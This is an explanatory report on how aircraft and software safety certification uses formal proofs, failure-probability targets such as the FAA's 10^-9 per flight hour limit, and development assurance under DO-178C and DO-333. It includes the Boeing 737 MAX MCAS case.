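# Formal Proofs and Probability Targets in Safety Certification, and What AI Regulation Could Adopt

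## Two kinds of safety evidence: proofs and probabilities

In safety certification, an authority examines a manufacturer's evidence and decides whether a product is safe enough to enter service. An airliner, for example, cannot carry passengers without a certificate. Regulators of aircraft, security products, industrial control systems and nuclear plants have accepted two kinds of evidence. One is a mathematical proof that a design meets a written requirement. The other is a calculation that the design's failure rate will be below a set limit. Proposals for regulating advanced AI draw on both.

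Flight-control software offers an example of the first kind. In November 2003, an analysis program named Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 could have no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. Analyzing the 132,000 lines of C took an hour and twenty minutes on a PC, according to *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the project page of the laboratory at École Normale Supérieure in Paris that built the tool.

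Astrée analyses software without running it. It computes a set of states that includes every state the software could reach, usually along with some it could not, and checks the whole set for errors. If no state in the set produces a division by zero, the real program cannot divide by zero. In one of the laboratory's small examples, a program raises a flag when a number X equals zero and later divides 1 by X only if the flag is down. An analyser that tracked only the range of X would find zero in the range and raise a false alarm. Astrée avoids this by also tracking the link between the flag and X. Each false alarm marks an operation that the analyser has failed to prove safe. At one false alarm per hundred risky operations, a program with 100,000 such operations would have a thousand left unproven. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas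 of Airbus therefore insist on eliminating false alarms entirely.

The result covers every input, including those no tester would think of. It depends on the analyser having correct models of the C language and the processor, and on the compiler preserving the source code's meaning when it translates it into machine instructions. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) lists faulty compilation among the hazards that designers can identify only once there is code to compile. The proof is also narrow, because a program that never divided by zero would pass even if it moved the elevator the wrong way.

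An aircraft might have two hydraulic pumps, either of which can move its control surfaces alone. Nobody can prove that a pump will never fail, because pumps wear out, but an engineer can estimate a failure rate by counting failures among similar pumps. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that each pump fails on average once in 10,000 hours. Each then has about a one in a thousand chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both on that flight is a thousandth of a thousandth, or about one in a million.

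That multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose one pump failure in fifty is what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which something such as contaminated fluid disables both pumps at once. The chance of losing both on a flight then rises to about one in 50,000, some twenty times the first figure, even though each pump is as reliable as before. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* accepts two layers of protection as independent only if someone can demonstrate that no potential for a common cause exists. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains its rules for airliner systems, similarly counts any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure. The applicant then cannot multiply their probabilities, and the rules do not allow any single failure to cause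 a catastrophe.

### The working vocabulary

A specification states precisely what a system must do or must never do, such as "never divide by zero." A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration, usually checked by a computer, that a model or program satisfies its specification, as in the A340 result. The techniques that produce such proofs are called formal methods. The main ones are abstract interpretation, which Astrée uses; theorem proving, in which software checks a chain of logical deductions; and model checking, in which software searches the possible states of a model for a violation.

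A probability target is a numerical limit on how often a defined failure may occur. Its unit depends on the system. For the pumps, it would be failures per hour. Failures per demand make more sense for a safeguard that stands idle until an emergency, such as a valve that must close when pressure climbs too high. The FAA limits catastrophic failures to about one per billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators estimate core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage a reactor's core.

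An assurance level is a grade that sets how rigorous development and checking must be. DO-178C, the aviation industry's standard for airborne software, has five. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) explains them by the worst effect that malfunctioning software could have on the aircraft. Level A has the most demanding objectives, and level E has none. Flight controls would be at level A and a passenger entertainment system at level E. Security evaluators use evaluation assurance levels, EAL 1 to EAL 7, and industrial control uses safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4.

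Applicants submit evidence to earn certification credit, which the glossary of Airworthiness Certification Services, a consultancy, defines as the authority's acceptance that a process, product or demonstration satisfies a certification requirement. If a regulator accepts the proof about division by zero, the manufacturer might be able to drop the tests that look for the same fault. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, sets terms for such substitutions. Without credit, a proof may still find bugs, but it adds to the expense of the tests the rules already require.

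The last term is the safety case, which Holloway and Graydon define, following a British defence standard, as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. For the pumps, the conclusion might be that the loss of both is acceptably rare. The evidence would be failure records, the reasoning would be the multiplication, and independence would be either argued for or listed as an assumption. Holloway and Graydon give a more troubling example of an assumption. An argument that designers have eliminated all the hazards they identified relies on their having identified every credible hazard. Holloway and Graydon also omit the words "compelling, comprehensible and valid" from the British definition, because a safety case may be none of these and still be a safety case.

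### Random and systematic failure

Hardware and software fail in different ways. EEMUA's *Random Hardware Failure* defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. In a pump, for example, a bearing wears or a seal hardens. Nobody can tell when a particular bearing will seize, but IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* notes that the failure rate across many bearings may be predictable, so engineers can use it in calculations.

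A systematic failure has a cause built into the product or the way people make and use it. The *systematic failure* entry (2014) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), calls the link to the cause deterministic and says that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove the cause. Software is the clearest example because code does not wear out, but hardware has systematic faults too. Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* describes a designer who chose a 3-volt capacitor where the circuit needed a 5-volt one. Every unit built to that design has the same weakness, so replacing a failed unit with an identical one does not fix the problem.

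Suppose a flight-control program divides by the difference between two sensor readings. It may work for years before the readings happen to be equal, but it will fail every time they are, on every aircraft that runs it. A second computer running the same program doesn't help, because it receives the same readings and fails at the same instant. Redundancy therefore doesn't reduce the risk from a design error shared by both channels, although it reduced the pumps' probability of failure from one in a thousand to one in a million.

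This is why the distinction determines which evidence a regulator will accept. Engineers can calculate a system's failure rate if they know the failure rates of its components. For design errors, the verification company Rapita Systems says "there is no agreed way" of calculating one. The committees that wrote the functional-safety standards therefore decided to include random failures in the probability analysis and leave out systematic ones, such as design errors, according to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*. A calculated failure probability of one in a million may therefore be correct but cover only the smaller part of the danger. The textbook chapter *Systematic Failures, Especially Software* lists software, the environment and ambiguous specifications among the factors that often dominate a system's real failure rate.

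Some argue that software failures can be treated statistically. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* accepts that a program which fails on some input will always fail on it, but notes that the inputs themselves may arrive at random. Suppose a program fails whenever certain sensor readings coincide, which happens by chance about once in ten years of flying. The program then fails at random at the same rate, which can properly be estimated from long operation. The argument is sound, but it has two awkward consequences. First, the rate depends on the program's surroundings as well as its code, so coarser sensors, whose readings coincide more often, would change it even if the code stayed the same. Second, engineers usually rewrite the software after a dangerous failure, and the chapter treats the rewritten version as a new item whose record has to start again.

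Some failures do not fit neatly into either the systematic or the random category. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, gave the example of stray photons that flip a bit in a computer's memory. The event is random, but no part has degraded, so Morgan judged the official definition of random failure incomplete.

### Evidence about the process

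Developers can prove that a program has a property only if someone can write the property down exactly and a tool can handle the program. To estimate a failure rate, they need parts that wear and records of how those parts wore. Much of what can go wrong in a complex product can't be ruled out by proof or given a failure rate, so every regime also uses a third kind of evidence, about how the developer worked.

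The FAA defines development assurance as planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that errors in requirements, design and implementation have been found and corrected. Engineers traditionally caught such errors through exhaustive testing and direct inspection, and still can for simple systems. In a highly integrated system, they either cannot determine all the states or would have to run too many tests. The applicant may then use development assurance, with a rigor that depends on how badly a malfunction could harm the aircraft.

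Software developers seeking certification usually write requirements at several levels of detail, review them, trace each one down to the code, and test the pieces and then the whole. Rapita Systems describes four reviews, of planning, development, verification and final certification, and says that certification authorities generally want a project to pass each before it moves on. IEC 61508, the IEC's standard for electronic safety systems, sets out a life cycle of sixteen steps, from first concept to disposal. Ladkin regards such schemes as a form of bookkeeping, because they give auditors a fixed list for checking that nobody skipped a necessary activity.

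Records like these are only indirect evidence of safety. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Graydon and Holloway observe that no requirement of DO-178C directly measures the software's contribution to safety, or even its correctness. Each requirement concerns something an assessor can check, such as whether a review took place or how much of the code the tests exercised. Defenders of the standards cite aviation software's excellent record, but Graydon and Holloway reply that careful developers might account for both the conformance and the record. Several participants in the workshop behind the paper believed that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared. Regulators therefore rely heavily on a kind of evidence whose effectiveness nobody has properly measured, though this doesn't show that the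 standards fail.

Proofs and calculations need this support as well. No proof tool can determine whether a specification requires the right behavior, and Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that defects in requirements cause more trouble than defects in implementation. The pump calculation is valid only if the factory built the pumps as designed and mechanics maintain them according to the manual.

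### Four questions for each regime

Aviation, security evaluation, industrial control and nuclear power combine the three kinds of evidence in different proportions. Four questions help to compare them.

Safety claims differ in what they cover. A proof may concern a design model, the source code, or the compiled program that runs, and a proof about one does not automatically carry over to the next. A probability may likewise cover anything from the failure of one valve to an accident in a whole plant.

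A regulator can welcome a piece of evidence without letting it replace anything else it requires. The FAA, for example, wants numerical analyses to complement engineering judgment, not replace it, and generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough.

A person or a program may check safety evidence. In the United States, the FAA authorizes private engineers, called designated engineering representatives, to approve certain data on its behalf. When engineers rely on a program's output without verifying it by other means, aviation rules require tool qualification, a separate procedure to establish that they can trust the program.

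The evidence does not cover everything that affects safety. DO-178C places all safety analysis outside its scope and takes the results from another process. The FAA's list of external events to consider includes gusts, lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage. A failure rate estimated from wear would not help predict an attack, because the attacker chooses when it happens. The FAA also does not consider it feasible at present to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots or mechanics. It asks specialists to judge whether the crew will notice a failure and respond in time, and if they decide it will, the analysis may assume the correct response.

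## Aircraft systems: the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A manufacturer seeking a certificate for an airliner must show that any catastrophic failure of the aircraft's systems is "extremely improbable," which means no more than about one occurrence per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA explains the requirement in its 2024 circular on system design, AC 25.1309-1B. The figure is much older and comes from the certification of Concorde.

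### Where the number comes from

In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of these to the design of aircraft systems, so they wanted all systems together to cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours. To check a new design against that total, engineers would have had to add up the probabilities of every catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. The regulators found this onerous. They assumed instead that an aircraft had at most a hundred such conditions and gave each an equal share:

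10⁻⁶ per hour × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

All three inputs are rough. An aircraft with 500 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would average one catastrophic failure every two million hours, five times the rate the regulators intended. The original accident rate is also in some doubt. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts from a worldwide rate of four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per ten million hours, and the regulators chose one per ten million as an improvement. On this account the target made systems four times safer, whereas on the first account it kept them about as safe as they already were.

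Authorities had earlier judged systems by whether they could survive a single fault. As designers added more functions whose loss would be catastrophic, authorities also needed a way to judge whether a complex system had enough redundancy. The FAA adopted the British figures in 1982, mainly to keep the growing number of critical systems from raising the risk of a catastrophic accident. In that first circular, the FAA described numerical analysis as a supplement to the judgment of its pilots and engineers, and it has kept that position. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to apply the 10⁻⁹ limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

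### Severity and allowed probability

The limit of 10⁻⁹ is the strictest step on a scale. The worse the effect of a failure condition, the rarer it has to be:

| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on passengers and others | Effect on the flight crew | Allowed probability | Average per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety or operation | Inconvenience | None on workload | No requirement | No requirement |
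| Minor | Slight reduction in capabilities or safety margins | Physical discomfort | Slight increase in workload | Probable | About 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Major | Significant reduction in capabilities or safety margins | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Physical discomfort or a significant increase in workload | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in capabilities or safety margins | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | Physical distress, or too much work to perform tasks reliably | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ |
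| Catastrophic | Normally loss of the aircraft | Multiple deaths | Death or incapacitation | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

A calculated probability below the range also complies. Manufacturers need not calculate anything for minor conditions, because the FAA regards ordinary industry practice as good enough. Nobody expects a "remote" condition on any given aircraft, but it may occur several times across a number of aircraft of the type. An "extremely improbable" condition should never occur on any aircraft of the type.

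In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) worked out what the strictest limit means for a fleet. If a thousand aircraft fly for thirty years, a failure condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a one in ten chance of occurring in the fleet. They did not think this requirement unreasonable, since each aircraft has many critical systems.

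Engineers assign a condition to a class by judgment, helped by tests and simulation. The class determines the allowed rate, which is 10,000 times lower for a catastrophic condition than for a major one, and affects how much analysis is needed. For a major condition, a manufacturer can often rely on the service record of similar equipment or on a qualitative argument that the system is redundant. For a hazardous or catastrophic condition, the FAA expects a detailed analysis, usually a quantitative one. But it may accept experienced judgment alone if the installation is very simple and conventional, or closely similar to one that already complies.

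### Calculating with hidden failures

To get an hourly figure, applicants divide the probability of a failure condition on a typical flight by the length of the flight. If the condition is dangerous only during landing, the FAA has them treat the flight as if it lasted one hour, so that hours of cruising do not lower the figure.

MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* argues that the FAA garbled the detailed instructions for this calculation in the 2024 edition and that applicants cannot follow them as written. For example, one expression contains an index with no definite value. The FAA also refers applicants to SAE ARP 4761, a fuller industry guide that they can use instead.

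The calculation is harder when a part can fail without anyone noticing. A standby pump that runs only if the main pump stops may have been broken for months when the crew needs it. The FAA calls such failures latent, and their probability grows with the time between checks. If a pump fails on average once in a million hours and mechanics check it every thousand hours, the chance that it is already broken rises to about one in a thousand just before each check.

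In the FAA's example, a catastrophe requires a latent failure, with a probability of 1/1000, and one further failure. To meet the limit, the further failure may happen about once per million hours:

1/1000 × 10⁻⁶ per hour = 10⁻⁹ per hour

If the second component fails more often, once per 100,000 hours, the probability of the latent failure has to drop to 1/10,000. Mechanics could achieve that for the standby pump by checking it ten times as often.

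The rule limits how far a manufacturer can trade one figure against the other. The manufacturer must first show that it cannot practically eliminate the latent failure, for instance by adding a monitor that alerts the crew. The probability of the latent failure may then not exceed 1/1000, and the failures that would complete the catastrophe may not together exceed about 10⁻⁵ per hour. These limits restrict how often aircraft fly with an undetected failure that may leave them one further failure from disaster, and how dangerous that state is. In one of the FAA's worked cases, a part fails four times per million hours and goes unchecked for a thousand hours, so the latent probability reaches 4/1000. The second failure is rare enough that the probability of both on a flight of two and a half hours is only 10⁻⁹. The design still does not comply, because 4/1000 exceeds the 1/1000 limit. Checking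 the part every 250 hours would reduce the latent probability to 1/1000.

The FAA allows some margin above its probability limits because data on component failures are seldom precise. It asks for a probability "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, and a calculated result of up to 3 × 10⁻⁹ can pass. It also allows a factor of three for hazardous conditions and two for major ones, and may accept more in particular cases where the probabilities are very low. Other inputs can be even less precise. The FAA lists two estimates of the chance that a flight includes a stall, and they differ by a factor of 200. The estimate from in-service observation is one in 100,000, and the one from a 2017 report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre is one in 20 million.

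### What the number leaves out

The FAA provides its numbers only for "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, such as wear in a pump. A design in which one failure would be catastrophic is unacceptable even if that failure is improbable, because engineers must assume that any single component will fail on any flight. The original Concorde standard therefore gave no number for an individual catastrophic condition. A narrow exception covers failures so implausible that no experienced person would expect them in practice, and the FAA forbids using probabilities to decide which failures qualify.

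The FAA also warns that the figure is not an accident-rate goal. If experience indicates that a failure can occur, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour does not make it extremely improbable.

The calculation does not assign a probability to crew mistakes. A manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly if the response requires no exceptional skill or strength and does not interfere with other safety tasks. In the current circular, the FAA adds that crew action should not replace proper system design. It also asks manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all.

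Manufacturers deal with errors in a complex design through development assurance rather than by assigning them a probability. Developers have to confirm that the requirements are complete and correct, that the design meets them, and that a fault in one part will not spread. For software, they can follow DO-178C. A failure-probability calculation for a flight-control computer may therefore include the failure rates of its processor and sensors, but no failure rate for its code.

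### Why testing cannot establish the number

One way to bring software into the calculation would be to run the finished system for a very long time and count its failures. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). After t hours without a failure, a tester can rule out, with 99% confidence, any rate high enough to make that probability less than 1%. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 0.01 gives the highest remaining rate:

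λ = 4.6/t

To bring this down to 10⁻⁹, the system must run for 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years, without failure. Even with a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year, reaching that total would take about 1,500 years, and any change to the software would restart the count.

The formula also shows why engineers can do the calculation for hardware. The same fleet would need about eighteen months to show a rate of 10⁻⁶. Engineers can measure two ordinary, independent components this way and multiply the results to get a figure that no test of the whole system could confirm.

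In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined the possible ways around this obstacle in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a system with a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. With one copy on test, the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years. Testing ten thousand copies reduces the wait to 114 years, but fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

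In practice, developers fix each bug as it appears, so the program improves during testing. Reliability growth models use the pace of improvement to estimate how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

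Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, and those that remain can cause failures very rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

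Running tests faster than real time helps with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a month and a tester can process each in a tenth of a second, the expected test time is sixteen days. A digital flight-control system, however, receives ten or more inputs per second, so testing at that rate would be no faster than real time.

Another approach applies the redundancy of the two hydraulic pumps to software. Three teams separately write versions of the same program, and a voting mechanism picks the majority answer. Suppose each version runs once per second and fails once per million runs. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about once per hundred million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in a single hour could be as high as about 1%.

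Knight and Leveson had already tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so even versions written by teams that never communicate will tend to fail on the same ones. A trial without joint failures also cannot establish independence at the level aviation needs. If two versions shared a fault that appeared once in ten million hours, testers who ran them for a century would probably never see it.

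Littlewood and Strigini also argued that an observer who begins with no opinion about a program and sees it run without failure for t hours should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. Even odds on a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion failure-free hours of observation. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the record of the development method, but that evidence is weak too. If a method has succeeded in all of n projects, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that it fails in the next project. Development assurance is therefore a poor basis for claiming a rate like 10⁻⁹, although it may well reduce the number of errors.

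They did not think formal proof had solved the problem either. A proof may contain a mistake, and it applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate. They thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of none for which it did.

The dispute over quantifying software reliability has continued. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can do this in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to people using their earlier argument to claim that aviation was right to certify software without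 trying to demonstrate 10⁻⁹, since nobody could. Littlewood and Strigini thought authorities should instead admit to limited confidence. Authorities could then keep the system out of service, or openly set a less strict requirement and defend it as a political decision about acceptable risk.

By 2011, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini welcomed this but pointed out that the result depends on whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers are correct. They also complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

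### The Boeing 737 MAX

Before calculating the probability of a failure, engineers have to decide how severe it would be, which often requires predicting what the pilots will do. Boeing misjudged both the severity and the pilots' response on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and activated when that sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). On October 29, 2018, a false reading on Lion Air flight 610 triggered it more than twenty times in about six minutes. The crew countered each command until the last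 few, which they did not fully reverse. All 189 people on board died. On March 10, 2019, another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing's safety assessment had classed unintended operation of MCAS in normal flight as major. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would immediately trim the aircraft to relieve the extra force on the controls, and that they would follow the emergency procedure they had memorized. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline,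 pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that pilots were supposed to respond within three seconds.

The major rating depended heavily on the pilots. Suppose MCAS misfired once per 100,000 flight hours, the highest rate allowed for a major condition, and the aircraft crashed whenever the crew mishandled it. To keep such crashes to one per billion hours, crews could mishandle no more than one misfire in 10,000. Boeing did not have to show that crews would meet this limit, because the FAA did not ask for a probability of crew error.

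There was early evidence that pilots might not respond as expected. In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and found the result catastrophic, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association. A simulator test with a stabilizer movement of 0.6 degrees nevertheless confirmed the major rating. Boeing eventually let MCAS move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees per command, according to AirInsight's report on the Indonesian investigation. After Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same, according to the NTSB.

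Boeing's simulator tests also moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but left out the false sensor reading that triggered MCAS. On the real flights, that reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which procedure to follow first. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault and landed safely, but MCAS activated several times on that flight too before the captain switched off the stabilizer's electric motor. The NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed, and that Boeing had not adequately considered the effect of several alerts at once. It noted that a 2002 study by the FAA and industry had reported that no method existed for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular design.

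The ban on catastrophic single failures did not prevent the reliance on one sensor, because Boeing had rated the failure major, not catastrophic. Satcom Guru's *Flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), an engineer's commentary, argues that even a hazardous rating would have required a two-channel, fail-safe design. The Indonesian investigators, whom AirInsight quotes, noted that the major rating did not oblige Boeing to analyze the failure more rigorously. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the investigators listed the single sensor among nine contributing factors. Because of the major rating, the limit of 10⁻⁹ never applied to the malfunction that caused the crashes.

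*Statement of Michael Stumo* (Stumo, 2020), Senate testimony by the father of a woman killed on the Ethiopian flight, cites an internal FAA risk assessment from December 2018, between the two accidents. The assessment projected at least 15 more MAX crashes without a fix. By the time of the assessment, the FAA had ordered a revised procedure for pilots and told Boeing to work on the software, but it did not ground the aircraft until after the second crash.

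### What changed after the crashes

The FAA (2020) cleared the MAX to fly again after a review of more than 22 months. Boeing had rewritten the software so that MCAS used both sensors, activated only once each time the angle of attack rose too high, and always left the pilots enough control to keep flying. The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safety not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The review had found an extremely remote failure in the flight-control computers that needed a prompt response from the pilots. To meet the requirement, Boeing added a monitor that detects false commands from the computers and shuts them down, even though the failure was so improbable.

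Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Section 115 instructed the FAA to emphasize that manufacturers must clearly document certain technical details and failure modes, and how long pilots take to respond to them. The FAA put this into the 2024 circular. A manufacturer that relies on crew action should now verify that the system gives the expected warning, that pilots will recognize it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. It should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and in complex situations it may need to confirm their opinion in a simulator or in flight. The NTSB had gone further in 2019, recommending that the FAA develop robust tools for checking assumptions about pilots and then require manufacturers to use them.

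The MAX had less influence on the rule the FAA adopted in August 2024. The FAA based that rule on the work of several advisory groups, one of which had reported in 2010. The rule added the hazardous class, which EASA already used, and the limits on latent failures. The FAA left 10⁻⁹ unchanged because it considers systems' safety record in service acceptable. Manufacturers still do not have to estimate how often crews will respond wrongly.

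## Aircraft software: formal proof as certification evidence under DO-333

Manufacturers leave software out of the failure-probability calculation and normally develop it under DO-178C. The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued DO-178C in December 2011 to replace DO-178B of 1992. At the same time, they issued a supplement, DO-333, which sets out when a formal proof can replace a test.

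### Requirements, tests and coverage

In a DO-178C project, engineers turn the system's needs into high-level software requirements, such as "the program never enters error state E1." From these they write low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code. At Airbus, each low-level requirement usually concerns a single function of the program. A compiler then translates the source code into the executable code that runs on the aircraft.

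Engineers check that each step's output complies with its input. They check requirements and source code by review and analysis. For executable code, DO-178B recognized only tests, and testers had to derive every test from a requirement. Some tests use inputs in the normal range, and robustness tests use abnormal ones.

The software level determines how many of these checks are compulsory. DO-178B had 66 objectives for level A, 65 for level B, 57 for level C and 28 for level D, according to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011). At each level, people outside the development team must do some of the checks, a requirement the standard calls independence.

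The extra objective at level A concerns structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests exercise. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means testers must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Suppose a warning should sound if the aircraft is low and is either flying slowly or has its landing gear up. These three conditions give eight possible cases, but four tests are enough. The warning should sound when the aircraft is low and slow with its gear down. It should be silent if the aircraft is high instead of low, or fast instead of slow. If the aircraft is low and fast but has its gear up, the warning should sound again.

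Coverage analysis also checks the requirements. If no test reaches a piece of code, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code serves no requirement. Rushby adds that tests derived from requirements can reach every branch only if the requirements branch in much the same way as the code. The criterion therefore forces developers to write very detailed requirements.

### A software level is not a failure rate

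The committee that wrote DO-178B had hoped to set numerical limits on software errors, but concluded that the methods it examined for estimating the probability of errors remaining after verification did not give results "in which confidence can be placed at the level required." DO-178B still allowed an applicant to propose a reliability model for certification credit, with a rationale and the authority's agreement. In *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Holloway (2015) noted that its successor, DO-178C, omits both the goal and the permission. Holloway thought a reader could reasonably infer that acceptance of such models had declined between 1992 and 2011.

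DO-178C also bars safety assessors from using software levels in their calculations as they use hardware failure rates, according to the wording quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). The limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls. To show compliance, the manufacturer calculates the contribution from hardware and develops the code to level A. No one shows that the code itself fails less than once per billion hours, and no feasible test could show it.

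Daniels and Tudor think the committee was right to refuse a number. Others argue that software failures can be treated statistically because the inputs arrive at random. Daniels and Tudor reply that the statistical models usually assume the same chance of success on every run, which is seldom true of real programs. A program that mishandles February 29 could start on March 1, 2016, run for 35,040 hours without an error, and then fail on February 29, 2020. A program whose counter overflows after 65,535 runs would succeed on each of those runs and fail on the next. These examples show that a long record can mislead, but they do not rule out an estimate for a program whose memory and surroundings engineers have examined for such patterns.

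The allowed failure rate falls by a factor of a hundred or more between classes of severity, while the software objectives all concern correctness, and higher levels just have more of them. Rushby asks how more evidence of correctness could make failures rarer. His preferred answer, which draws on earlier work by Bertolini, Strigini and Littlewood, is that the objectives raise the probability that the software is perfect, meaning it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. An assessor might doubt that level A software is perfect but still consider it more likely to be perfect than level B software.

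An assessor could turn this into a failure rate:

probability of failure in an hour = probability that the software is imperfect × probability that imperfect software fails in an hour

If the chance of imperfection were one in a thousand, and imperfect software failed once per million hours, the expected failure rate would be 10⁻⁹ per hour. But every aircraft of a type runs the same code, so the whole fleet has either perfect software or software that fails once per million hours. The one in a thousand figure would also be hard to support. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for judging a development method on its record alone, it would require 998 successful projects and no unsuccessful ones.

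### From alternative method to supplement

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative to the methods it described. An applicant had to show that the new method met the intent of each objective it replaced, but the standard seldom stated that intent. Rushby gives coverage analysis as an example. A proof might check the code more thoroughly than any set of tests and still fail to serve the analysis's other two purposes, which are to force detailed requirements and to expose useless code.

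Airbus started moving formal tools from research into its software teams in 2001, and negotiated the use of proofs with the certification authorities under these terms. A subgroup of the committee revising DO-178B then drafted general rules. According to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a conference presentation, the subgroup's chairs came from NASA and the engine-control company Aero Engine Controls, and its members included engineers from Airbus, Eurocopter and Rockwell Collins. Several of them described the draft in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010). Under DO-333, an applicant can use formal methods for a few objectives or make them the main evidence for many.

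### What an applicant has to show

Engineers must write the requirement or model in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning. The analysis must also be sound, which means it never reports a property as true when it may be false. Many popular bug-finding tools are not sound because they are built to find likely errors, so when they find none, that does not prove the software has none.

Applicants must describe and justify every assumption behind the proof. For example, a proof that a calculation cannot overflow may assume that an airspeed sensor never reports more than 600 knots. Someone has to show that the sensor, or the code that reads it, enforces that limit. If engineers translated the requirement from ordinary language, a reviewer must also confirm that the formal version is at least as strict as the original. Brown and colleagues warn that this may be difficult when the two versions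 are very different.

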